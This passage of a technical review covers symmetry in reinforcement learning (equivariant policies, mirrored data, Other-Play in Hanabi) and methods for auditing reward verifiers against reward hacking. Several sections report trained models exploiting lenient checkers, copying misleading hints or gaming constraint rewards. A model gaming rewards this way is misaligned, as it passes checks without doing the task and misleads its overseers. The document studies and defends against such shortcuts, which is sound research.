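Designers have three main ways to make a policy respect a symmetry. One is to use an equivariant network, which guarantees the symmetry by tying weights together. For example, a single-layer cart-pole policy that turns four inputs into scores for "left" and "right" ordinarily has eight weights and two biases. Mirroring the state negates the inputs and must swap the scores, so the weights for "right" must be the negatives of the weights for "left", and the biases must be equal, which reduces the free parameters from ten to five.

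Van der Pol and colleagues automate this step. They take any weight matrix W and average it over the group:

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g,

where |G| is the number of transformations, L_g transforms the inputs and K_g the outputs. If the original weights on the pole's angle were 3 for "right" and 1 for "left", the average is +1 and −1.

The second option keeps an ordinary network and adds a mirrored copy of every recorded step to the training data. This needs care with PPO, which divides an action's new probability by its old one. Suppose the policy pushed right with probability 0.9 in some state, but would have pushed left with probability only 0.01 in the mirrored state. If an update raises the probability of pushing left there to 0.05, the ratio for the mirrored copy is 5, although the policy has barely changed. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning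 Task Symmetric Robot Policies*, divide by the original step's 0.9 instead, which gives about 0.06. They argue that the copy could have come from a mirrored policy, which would have taken that action with probability 0.9. Cart-pole training was unstable with the naive ratio but stable in all five runs with theirs. Their method assumes that the policy starts out roughly symmetric, and it did worse when the network's initial weights were large.

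The third option is a mirror penalty, which adds

w × ‖K_g[π(s)] − π(L_g[s])‖²

to the training loss. Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero for any equivariant policy, even one that never moves the robot.

In Mittal and colleagues' cart-pole and climbing tasks, training on mirrored data gave the highest reward and the fastest learning. The penalty made policies more symmetric but slowed learning, and raising w slowed it further. Mittal and colleagues explain that when a policy has found a better action in one of two mirrored states, the penalty pulls the two states' actions together regardless of which earns more. Training on mirrored data favours the better action because it evaluates both against the same value function.

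This ranking may not hold on other tasks. Mittal and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on animated walking characters in which the penalty often beat mirrored data. On the video game Pong, van der Pol and colleagues' equivariant network learned faster than two methods based on transformed data.

Strict equivariance also has a practical drawback. When a four-legged robot stands still with its legs evenly placed, its mirror image is the same state. An equivariant policy can't lift the right front foot first, because it would have to lift the left one too. Only chance or the environment can break the symmetry. Real robots also have uneven loads and worn motors, so Mittal and colleagues preferred methods that encourage symmetry without guaranteeing it.

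### A robot that turns around to climb

Mittal and colleagues distinguish motion symmetry from task symmetry. In motion symmetry, matching legs move alike, as in a trot. In task symmetry, the robot handles mirrored goals in mirrored ways.

In one study, a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, was trained to climb onto a box. Climbing a tall box requires an uneven, non-repeating sequence of leg movements, so a reward for even movements would discourage solutions that work. But climbing a box behind the robot is the same task as climbing one in front, since the robot's front and back are nearly alike. A task-symmetric robot can climb backwards by using its hind legs the way it uses its front legs to climb forwards.

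Ordinary training usually produced a robot that could climb in only one direction. When the box was behind it, the robot turned around, climbed, and turned again on top to face the required way. A robot trained with mirrored data climbed directly in either direction. The difference was clearest when the experimenters trained the robot only on boxes in front of it and then began to vary its starting direction. All the policies failed at first, but the one trained on mirrored data recovered almost immediately.

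The table compares ordinary PPO with PPO on mirrored data. The gap is the largest difference in reward between equivalent goals, such as a box in front and a box behind.

| Task | Ordinary: reward | Ordinary: gap | Mirrored data: reward | Mirrored data: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | −2.51 | 0.353 | −1.93 | 0.003 |
| Climbing a box | 15.5 | 1.02 | 17.5 | 0.12 |
| Pushing a cube | 16.3 | 2.26 | 18.4 | 0.42 |
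| Turning a cube with three fingers | 2,153 | 75.8 | 2,285 | 7.9 |

The gains also held on a real ANYmal robot. Policies from ordinary training made it spin quickly, which often disrupted its perception and caused missteps. The policy trained on mirrored data avoided these unnecessary turns.

### Faster learning is the usual goal

A robot that turns around still does the task but earns less reward than one that climbs directly, so turning around is a wasteful strategy rather than a spurious one. Most research on symmetry in control addresses this kind of inefficiency and aims to speed up learning rather than remove shortcuts. Van der Pol and colleagues report faster convergence on cart-pole, a grid world and Pong. *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2026) proves that known symmetries reduce the experience a learner needs. In *PRISM* (unrelated to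 the reward-modelling method of the same name), Van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026) add a mirror penalty for simulated robots with several rewards, some of which arrive only at the end of an episode. They also aim to improve sample efficiency and generalization.

These results don't show whether a symmetric policy avoids shortcuts. Suppose a robot has to run to a target that is on its left or its right equally often, and running gives a reward of 1 in either direction. The reward function is flawed and also rewards sliding on the belly. The table shows the average reward of three strategies under three versions of the flaw.

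| Reward for sliding | Always run | Always slide | Slide left, run right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to the left, 0.2 to the right | 1 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 to the left, 0.8 to the right | 1 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 both ways | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

A policy that must treat left and right alike can't use the last strategy. In the first row, this constraint makes real running the best available choice. In the second, the policy slides both ways because sliding earns more on average. In the third, the flaw is symmetric, so the constraint speeds up learning to slide because each successful slide to the left also teaches the policy to slide to the right. Symmetry in the policy therefore removes a shortcut only if the shortcut's average reward over the orbit is lower than that of a real solution.

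### When the symmetry is only partly true

In the first row, the policy gives up reward that the designer never intended to give. The same constraint can also make it lose intended reward. For example, if a fixed obstacle blocks a robot's path on only one side, a policy that ignores the difference between the sides will walk into it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) shows how far such an error can spread.

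They replace the true reward R_N with its average over the group:

R_E(s, a) = average over g of R_N(gs, ga).

They average the dynamics in the same way, which gives an artificial process that is exactly symmetric. At each state and action, let ε_R be the absolute difference between the true and averaged rewards. Let ε_P be the total variation distance between the true and averaged dynamics, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of next states. Estimating a value from the next step's reward and the value of the next state then goes wrong by at most

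δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P, where V_max = R_max / (1 − γ),

and R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute terms. Where the symmetry holds, δ is zero. Where it doesn't, the constraint is what the earlier section on choosing symmetries called incorrect equivariance.

This error spreads because each state's value depends on the values of the states that follow. If Q_N and Q_E are the best achievable values in the true and averaged processes, then

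largest |Q_N − Q_E| ≤ (largest δ) / (1 − γ).

With accurate dynamics, a reward error of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the value error is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. The error reaches this bound if an agent earns 0.6 per step in the left room and 0.4 in the mirrored right room, and can never leave the room it starts in. The averaged reward is 0.5 in both rooms, an error of 0.1 per step. The true value of the left room is 0.6 / 0.01 = 60, and its averaged value is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If the agent passed through the mismatched state only once, the error would be at most 0.1, so the bound describes the worst case.

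Errors in the dynamics are worse. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, V_max is 100, and an ε_P of 0.01 gives a bound of 198. Since all values lie between −100 and 100, this bound guarantees almost nothing. Real violations can be much larger. For example, if an obstacle blocks a move in one of four rotated positions, ε_P is 0.75 at the blocked position and 0.25 at the other three.

Chang and colleagues show how errors spread in a grid world by rotating the goal 90 degrees while leaving the obstacles in place. The largest errors appear where an obstacle overlaps open floor in the rotated version, and smaller errors extend into the surrounding cells. An equivariant policy trained in this grid world also chose poor moves.

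### Turning the symmetry off where it breaks

Their remedy is a gate, which decides for each state and action whether to apply the symmetry. Training works as follows:

1. Two networks learn to predict the next state. One must respect the symmetry and the other is unconstrained.
2. The method measures how much the two predictions disagree. They should agree where the symmetry holds and differ where it breaks.
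3. It labels unusually large disagreements as broken symmetry, usually those above the mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations, and trains the gate on these labels.
4. The value estimate comes from an equivariant network where the gate is off and from an ordinary network where it is on.

The policy has a separate gate that depends only on the state and turns on if the symmetry seems to break for any action there. The error bound falls to zero if this gate is perfect, and otherwise depends on the largest error the gate misses. Catching 99% of the violations therefore doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee if the missed ones are equally large, though it may help a great deal in practice.

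The table summarizes how the method compared with ordinary training and with strictly equivariant networks. The last five tasks are simulated robots.

| Task | Result of the gated method |
|---|---|
| Grid world, no obstacles | Matched the strictly equivariant network |
| Grid world with obstacles | Did best at every number of obstacles, with a growing lead |
| Hopper (one leg) | Learned fastest, but ordinary training ended slightly higher |
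| Ant (four legs) | Learned fastest and ended highest |
| Swimmer | Ended slightly below the strictly equivariant network |
| Fetch Reach (arm, position only) | About the same as the strictly equivariant network |
| UR5e Reach (arm, position and orientation) | Did best, while strictly equivariant training became unstable or collapsed |

Consistent with the theory, strict symmetry did best on Swimmer, where the symmetry is nearly exact, and failed on the UR5e arm, where collisions and joint limits break it. The extra networks slow training, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little over ordinary training when something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere. The designer also needs to know roughly how common symmetry violations are, since a high disagreement threshold worked better on Ant and a low one on Fetch Reach.

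The gate can undo the symmetry's suppression of shortcuts, because disagreement between predictors doesn't indicate whether a difference is legitimate. In some grid-world experiments, Chang and colleagues also had the networks predict the reward, so that the gate would detect cells that carried a penalty. With the sliding robot, that version could learn that sliding left earns more reward than sliding right, treat the difference as broken symmetry, and let the unconstrained policy exploit the flaw. A designer who suspects the reward is flawed should train the gate on the dynamics alone, or list by hand where the symmetry really fails.

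### Levers and strangers

Symmetry can remove shortcuts more directly when it changes which behavior is rewarded in training. The best example comes from cooperative games in which two players share a reward. Agents for these games are usually trained by self-play, in which a policy plays with a copy of itself. The two copies often settle on an arbitrary convention that earns full reward in training but fails with other partners. This convention is a spurious strategy if the designer wants an agent that can play with strangers.

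*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they give the highest reward. But nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so two players who trained separately choose the same one only 1/9 of the time and receive 0.11 on average.

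Other-Play, their alternative, relabels the partner's policy at random with a symmetry φ of the game, and maximizes the average reward:

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the expected reward and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy. Relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers among themselves and leaves the odd one alone.

| Strategy | Self-play | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|
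| Always pull one particular lever that pays 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Pick at random among the nine that pay 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Always pull the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Other-Play therefore chooses the odd lever, and would do so even if its reward were only 0.12. Strangers who reason this way all make the same choice, but they receive slightly less reward than a pair with a shared convention. By contrast, a single agent in a symmetric process loses no reward by using a symmetric policy.

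During training with this objective, each player sees its own randomly relabelled copy of the game in every episode. The relabellings must be independent, because if both players saw the same one, they could still adopt a convention such as choosing "the lever marked 3".

### Other-Play in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give limited hints about colour or number, and try to play the cards of each of five colours in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. Relabelling the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the symmetry group has 5! = 120 elements, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes.

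Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, an existing self-play method. They also tested SAD with an auxiliary task, predicting whether a card is playable. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and paired them with one another in a test called cross-play.

| Training | Score with its training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
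| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The difference between the two columns is analogous to a hacking gap. It was over 21 points for SAD and 2 for the full combination, although their training scores were almost identical. Other-Play improved cross-play with and without the auxiliary task, but the auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone.

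Some conventions survived training with Other-Play. In one SAD pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card". Other-Play eliminates conventions like this because the fifth colour has a different name for each player. But one agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect that rule, so the agent could earn full reward in training and still confuse a new partner. Cross-play scores were almost perfect among the simplest networks and fell as the networks grew more complex and developed different strategies.

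Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots, averaging 15.75 points with an Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. When the two bots' games with the same deck were compared, the Other-Play bot did better on 15 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3. The self-play bot came from an earlier project, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap. Even with the Other-Play bot, 45% of the games ended early because the players used up their allowed mistakes.

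### Several best policies that don't fit together

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best rule that independent designers could adopt. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this argument assumes a single best policy, and that some games have several.

The counterexample has two players, two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other chose. They have to guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they have to guess again.

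The first round is worth 0 on average. The players match in that round half the time, and they then earn 1 more if both repeat their choice or both switch, so either shared rule is worth 0.5 in total on average. If one player repeats and the other switches, they lose 1 instead, for an average total of −0.5. Relabelling the levers can't turn one rule into the other, since "repeat" means the same whatever the levers are called, so Other-Play values both rules equally. If half of all training runs learn each rule, players paired from separate runs average 0.

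Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain much of the gap between training and cross-play scores for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi. To fix the formal problem, they propose that each designer train several policies, use an agreed function that ignores labels to score how each one plays, and keep the highest-scoring one. They prove that this is optimal when designers share an algorithm but no labels, and it came close to the best possible score in two small games.

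They nevertheless consider it unsatisfactory, because the scoring function can be a random network that everyone has agreed to use, which is just another arbitrary convention. In their second game, one player has an extra task at the end, which makes the players distinguishable. The best policies under Other-Play have one designated player switch levers when the first round fails, but the choice of player is arbitrary. A sensible stranger would pick at random, but Other-Play never learns that policy, so no tie-break can select it.

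Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers should share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Later replies

Some later methods, unlike Other-Play, don't require knowing the symmetries in advance. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) builds a sequence of policies. The first level learns to play with a random partner, and each later level learns to play with the one below. Hu and colleagues had found that this approach gave poor cross-play, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other methods in Hanabi. The method would still fail in the lever game. With a random partner, a lever with a reward of 1 yields 0.1 on average and the odd lever yields 0.09, so the first level picks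 one of the nine levers with a reward of 1.

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) keep Other-Play but learn a larger group of symmetries. Their group contains every relabelling that turns the best self-play policies into equally good ones, even if it changes the rules of the game. Suppose one convention earns a point immediately and another earns it a step later. Swapping them isn't a symmetry of the game, because the rewards come at different times, but the total reward is the same. With the larger group, Other-Play trains an agent to cope with a partner who uses either convention.

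They give two criteria for choosing the group. It should connect a policy to a wide range of others that a partner might use, and those others should all be good. A group that contains only the identity fails the first criterion and reduces Other-Play to self-play. A group that can turn any policy into any other fails the second, because the agent then learns to play with a random partner. In their experiments, the learned group gave better cross-play than the exact symmetries of the game. They accept that best policies can still be incompatible if no relabelling in the group connects them, so their method reduces Treutlein and colleagues' problem but does not remove it.

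*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) found arbitrary conventions in language models that had no training on the game. In the simplest game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair earns 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off as a free signal, or let Bob see the animal, which reduces their reward by 5. If the players haven't agreed what the light means, guessing from it earns 0 on average, while revealing the animal earns 10 − 5 = 5. Other-Play's objective also favors revealing the animal, because swapping "on" and "off" for one player makes the signal worthless.

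Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that any convention would be arbitrary, then used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, said it was natural for "on" to mean the dog. Replacing "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue" changed how often several models revealed the animal, although the payoffs were the same. When the prompt said the partner was an identical copy, the rate at which GPT-5.2 revealed the animal fell from about 75% to about 5%. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2, though more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reveal it more often.

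Hayler and colleagues gave every model the same short text of general coordination principles, with no conventions for a particular game. The models then consistently chose the safe 5 points. This remedy resembles Treutlein and colleagues' proposal to share only high-level ideas.

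## Testing the verifier before training and the policy afterwards

An added symmetry check can fail in ways that don't show in the training reward. It may reject right answers, or the policy may find a shortcut that still works under the listed changes. A designer can test the verifier for faults before training, using only example answers and some computing time. Shortcuts that nobody predicted show up only in the trained policy, so the policy needs its own tests after training.

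### Transforming known answers

The test before training takes an answer known to be correct, such as the reference answer, and edits it in two ways. The verifier should still accept the answer after an edit that keeps its meaning, such as writing 0.5 as 1/2, and reject it after an edit that changes its meaning, such as adding 1. Nobody has to grade the edited answers, because the type of edit determines the correct verdict.

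In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) ran this test on four common checkers of mathematical answers, using 43 kinds of edit and 4,990 reference answers. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. The table shows how the checkers treated edits that kept the meaning.

| Checker | Accepted | Returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% |
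| Cascade (compares text, then numbers, then algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The best and worst checkers differ by 41 points. The last two rows show the same public library with different settings. The two configurations disagreed on about half of the answers, so changing one setting can greatly change the reward.

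Spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures in math-verify's LaTeX setting. A paired reward built on that checker could therefore treat two identical answers as inconsistent if the model ended only one of them with a full stop.

The cascade never rejected a right answer, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them. A designer should count crashes and timeouts separately from rejections, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to reject them all. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, for example, a validator called jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. This result is no evidence that it would reject a parseable call with the wrong values.

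### A tolerance that accepts wrong answers

The cascade also accepted some answers that were off by one. It treats two numbers as equal if

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|.

The allowed error grows with the reference. It is 0.05 for a reference of 500, so 501 fails, and 1 for a reference of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. For a reference of 1,000,000, an answer can be off by 100. Xin found that the cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more.

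A relative tolerance may suit physical measurements, but a count has to match exactly. A verifier that applies a relative tolerance to counts has a wrong invariance, because its verdict stays the same under a change that makes the answer wrong. Training a policy with this verifier on sums of large numbers would do little to teach the policy to get the last digits right.

The cascade accepted 16% of off-by-one errors across all the answers Xin tested, but this average depends on what share of the reference answers were large. It would be 0% on a dataset with only small answers and 100% on one with only large answers. The designer should therefore break down the results by the type and size of the answer.

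### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing tests a verifier on many automatically generated outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* runs each output through two verifiers, one with deliberate bugs and one with stricter rules. Any output that only the buggy verifier accepts is a possible exploit. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of faulty tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. These rates don't measure how often real verifiers fail, since the author planted the bugs.

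The repairs differed in how much they reduced false positives. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. Checking for contradictory final answers did not lower it further, and comparing numbers more strictly brought it to zero. For code, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the verifier stopped accepting printed text as a result, and to zero when it ran hidden tests. A designer can likewise add symmetry checks one at a time to see which ones reject wrong outputs that the existing checks accept.

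Some of the faulty outputs should be held out from the repair. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained language-model judges on short strings that had fooled them. This prevented the policy from collapsing in later training, but a new search found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Repairs can also make a verifier too narrow. When *Before the Model Learns the Bug* replaced math-verify with a stricter checker, the false positives disappeared, but the share of outputs the checker could read fell from 90% to 76%.

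### Mistakes that repeat across prompts

An audit may find more faults than a designer has time to repair. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests prioritizing mistakes that the model makes on many prompts and that the verifier accepts on most of those prompts.

The experiment used a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, trained on the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. There were only 100 possible answers, so the exact probability of each one could be computed. On every problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. This fixed the false-positive rate, and only the number of problems that shared the same wrong answer varied.

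Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each problem had its own wrong answer, and 16% were wrong when all 64 problems shared one. That second figure ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. True accuracy was 97.4% with separate wrong answers and 84.0% with a shared one. The difference was larger with GRPO, where the proportion of wrong answers fell by 10 points when the wrong answers were different and rose by 66 points when they were the same.

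Li and colleagues explain this by the fact that all the problems use the same network weights. When training rewards a wrong answer on one problem, it can make that answer more likely on others too. Rejecting the answer has the opposite effect. In a simplified version, the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p on every prompt, a fraction u of the prompts accept it, and a fraction V of all the model's answers pass. Relative to the average reward, the wrong answer earns 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. The overall push on this answer is then proportional to

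p × [u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V] = p × (u − V).

If 60% of all answers pass, training discourages a wrong answer that 30% of the prompts accept and encourages one that 80% accept. As the policy improves, the overall pass rate V rises, so fewer wrong answers pass often enough to be encouraged.

A control experiment supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer affected the result. But the formula leaves out other influences of similar size, so it can't predict the outcome of a run. At the two highest learning rates, even a wrong answer accepted on only one problem became more common.

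They also compared two ways to repair a verifier that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all 64 problems and one specific to each. Removing the shared answer eliminates as many false positives as removing the 64 specific ones, so the two repairs would score the same in an ordinary audit.

| Repair | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Remove the shared wrong answer | 98.7% |
| Remove the 64 specific wrong answers | 90.9% |

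Tripling the learning rate increased the difference from 8 points to 38. The training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference. A policy with separate parameters for each problem also showed a 6-point difference, so shared weights explain most of the 38-point difference but little of the 8-point one.

### Checks that apply to only some tasks

These results may matter for symmetry checks that cover only part of a dataset, such as squaring the numbers in the sorting task, which works only for lists without negatives. Li and colleagues did not study symmetry checks or large language models, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their small experiment.

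Suppose a check covers 70 of 100 tasks, and 60% of all outputs pass. If the policy uses the shortcut equally often on every task, only 30% of those attempts earn reward. This is below the 60% average, so training should discourage the shortcut, even on the 30 tasks the check doesn't cover. Li and colleagues saw something similar when their model's wrong answers were spread evenly across the problems. Training suppressed a shared wrong answer even when the verifier accepted it on half of the problems.

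Now suppose the policy can tell the two kinds of task apart, and it uses the shortcut in 40% of its attempts at the uncovered tasks and 5% of its attempts at the covered ones. With one attempt per task, that makes 12 rewarded uses and 3.5 unrewarded ones on average, so the shortcut succeeds 77% of the time. Because this is above the average success rate, training is likely to encourage the shortcut.

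A designer can measure whether the verifier favors a shortcut by comparing the pass rate of outputs that use it with the overall pass rate. Choosing the tasks for the check at random in each round may also help, because the policy then can't learn which tasks are safe to cheat on. If the check runs half the time, the shortcut earns 0.5 on average and a real solution earns 1, so the policy still has a reason to use the shortcut on tasks it can't solve.

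### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Some false positives do not damage the policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied existing faults in MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained one set of models with these tests as the reward, and another with about 105 extra tests per task instead. Both sets used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. In advance, Zhang fixed the main analyses and set 1.5 points as the largest loss of accuracy that would count as harmless.

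After 400 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with the stricter reward were 0.20 points more accurate on new tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The original tests had given 8.37 points more reward during training. They overstated the models' ability but did little to reduce it.

About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share stayed almost constant throughout training. It did not grow in 800-step runs with two other model families either, though for one family the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors rather than teaching the models to exploit the tests.

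The faults in MBPP are specific to each task, so no single wrong program works everywhere, which may be why the damage was small. But if Li and colleagues' explanation is right, such mistakes should become rarer, whereas Zhang found that they persisted. Listing the names of trains, by contrast, works on every puzzle of that type, and the hacking gap grew there. The MBPP result is therefore weak evidence that a general shortcut would be harmless.

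Zhang's audit is easy to copy. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The tasks with the highest rates were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (the rank correlation was 0.80). Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of these false positives. However, a rate of zero can mislead on hard tasks, because too few programs may pass the original tests to give a reliable rate. On one such task, only one of the 16 programs passed them.

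The stricter tests were also sometimes wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and judged only 48% to be wrong. In other cases, the tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task didn't allow. A hacking gap measured against such tests would greatly overstate the number of shortcuts.

### Verifiers that score too high

The direction of a verifier's errors matters as well as their number. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and a model must name the features that caused the decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several faulty verifiers and tracked its true score.

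Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error (how often it prefers the worse of two explanations) and whether it scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). The model's true score started at 0.73. Where there were two runs, the table shows their average.

| Verifier | Selection error | Final true score | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
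| Exact | 0 | 0.87 | The model improved |
| Does not penalize irrelevant features | 0.21 | 0.65 | The model named too many features |
| Checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.50 | 0.71 | Almost every answer earned full reward, so there was little to learn from |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.66 | Random errors weakened the signal |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | Below 0.05 | 0.86 | No clear harm |

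Adding an irrelevant feature to a correct explanation would expose the fault in the second row. The score should fall, but this verifier leaves it unchanged. Testing only changes that shouldn't affect the score would miss the problem.

For the same amount of selection error reaching the updates, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A second implementation found a difference in the same direction, but the size of the difference was very uncertain. In that implementation, the verifier that ignored irrelevant features did much less damage, between 0.02 and 0.10 points of true score, compared with 0.22 in the first. The audit is therefore better for comparing verifiers than for predicting how much true score a run will lose.

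These results favour a check that is slightly too strict over one that is slightly too lenient, but excess strictness can also lower the trained model's performance. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which correcting wrongful rejections raised the model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### What the training record can't show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that watching the training run closely can't, in general, reveal the verifier's remaining errors. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, one right and one wrong. If both were right, the prompts, answers, rewards and updates would be exactly the same, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of right answers.

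An experiment with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, demonstrates the problem. The model has to replace a sequence of digits according to some rules, but the verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt includes a hint that ends correctly but starts wrongly, so copying it earns full reward. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were right. The model had seen many examples of this shortcut in earlier training, which made the shortcut easy to find.

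Moya and colleagues then labeled some of the accepted answers as correct or incorrect and used the labels to steer the updates away from the errors. When a quarter of the accepted answers were labeled, 95.2% of the model's final answers were correct.

A symmetry check also adds information that the original verifier lacks, because the designer knows that a correct answer must remain correct under the symmetry transformation. But once the check becomes part of the reward, you can't use the stricter verifier's verdicts to find the wrong answers it accepts either.

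### Keeping some transformations out of the reward

The designer should therefore reserve at least one transformation for measurement, and it has to change something that the rewarded transformations leave unchanged. If the reward uses random shuffles, reversing the list adds nothing, because a reversal is one of the possible shuffles. Adding 10 to every number is more useful, as the table keyed on the largest number showed. In group theory terms, the reserved transformation has to lie outside the group that the rewarded transformations generate.

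The hacking gap is worth measuring under both kinds of change throughout training. Helff and colleagues saw the gap between their two verifiers open clearly only after about step 250, so a single early test could have missed it. If the gap under shuffling stays near zero while the gap under adding 10 grows, the policy is probably moving to another shortcut. The designer may then add the second change to the reward, but will need a new change to measure the gap.

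Transformations also can't detect a failure in an aspect of the response that no check covers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards for obeying constraints such as including exactly five numbers. On average across five model settings, training raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27% to 45%, but a language-model judge's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. In a separate test of existing models, DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number constraint by replying with little more than five numbers. Judging a sample of complete answers by hand would reveal such failures.

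The same sample can show what share of all right answers the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A low rate at the end may only mean that the policy has stopped writing right answers in the style that the verifier rejects. In one case they describe, a policy switched to Chinese because the verifier rejected answers in English.

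### A control run with plain augmentation

With a symmetry reward, the model often both sees more versions of each task and earns reward only if its behaviour holds up across them. To separate these effects, the designer can train a second copy of the model on the same transformed tasks but reward each one separately. J1's judges with separate rewards for the two orders are such a control.

Plain augmentation would probably not remove the main shortcut in the train puzzles. The model would see the new names in the prompt and could list those instead, and the ordinary verifier would accept them. If the model trained with augmentation stopped listing names anyway, isomorphic verification would be unnecessary.

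Both copies should generate the same amount of text and receive the same number of updates. If the paired reward needs two answers per task, the control should produce two as well. Extra verifier runs also use computing time, which matters if each executes a large program.

Zhang's experiment is a good model for the rest of the design because it varied only the reward and fixed the success criterion beforehand. Even with five seeds per reward, it couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than 1.5 points, so a designer who expects a smaller improvement will need more runs.

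### Reading the results

Suppose a model learns to write sorting programs. Its reward requires each program to pass the visible tests and to work on shuffled copies of the lists. The designer also tests the programs on lists with 10 added to every number, but leaves those lists out of the reward. A control run trains on the shuffled tasks separately, with an ordinary reward.

The table shows the control and four possible outcomes of the main run, as percentages of all programs written for new tasks. Each of the first three columns adds another requirement. "Right" means correct on a large set of independent tests. The last column shows programs that are right but fail the shuffling check.

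| Outcome | Passes visible tests | Also works when shuffled | Also works with 10 added | Right | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 88 | 70 | 56 | 55 | 1 |
| Check worked | 76 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 1 |
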